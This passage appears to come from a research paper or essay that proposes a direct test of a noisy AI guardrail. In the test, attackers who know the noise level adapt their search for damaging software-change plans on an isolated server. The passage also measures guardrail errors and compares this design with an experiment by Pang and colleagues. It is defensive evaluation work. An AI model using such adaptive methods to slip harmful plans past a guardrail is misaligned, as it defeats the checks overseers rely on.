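A direct test would be feasible where a program can check harm quickly, such as when the plans are changes to software on an isolated server. Researchers could let attackers who know the noise level adjust their search to it, and count how many of the plans they find do real damage. They would also need to measure, at each noise level, how often the guardrail makes mistakes and how often honest users choose the riskier of two plans. Pang and colleagues' experiment is a useful model because they report the attacker's success and the detector's accuracy at the same noise levels, but their attacker didn't adapt to the noise.
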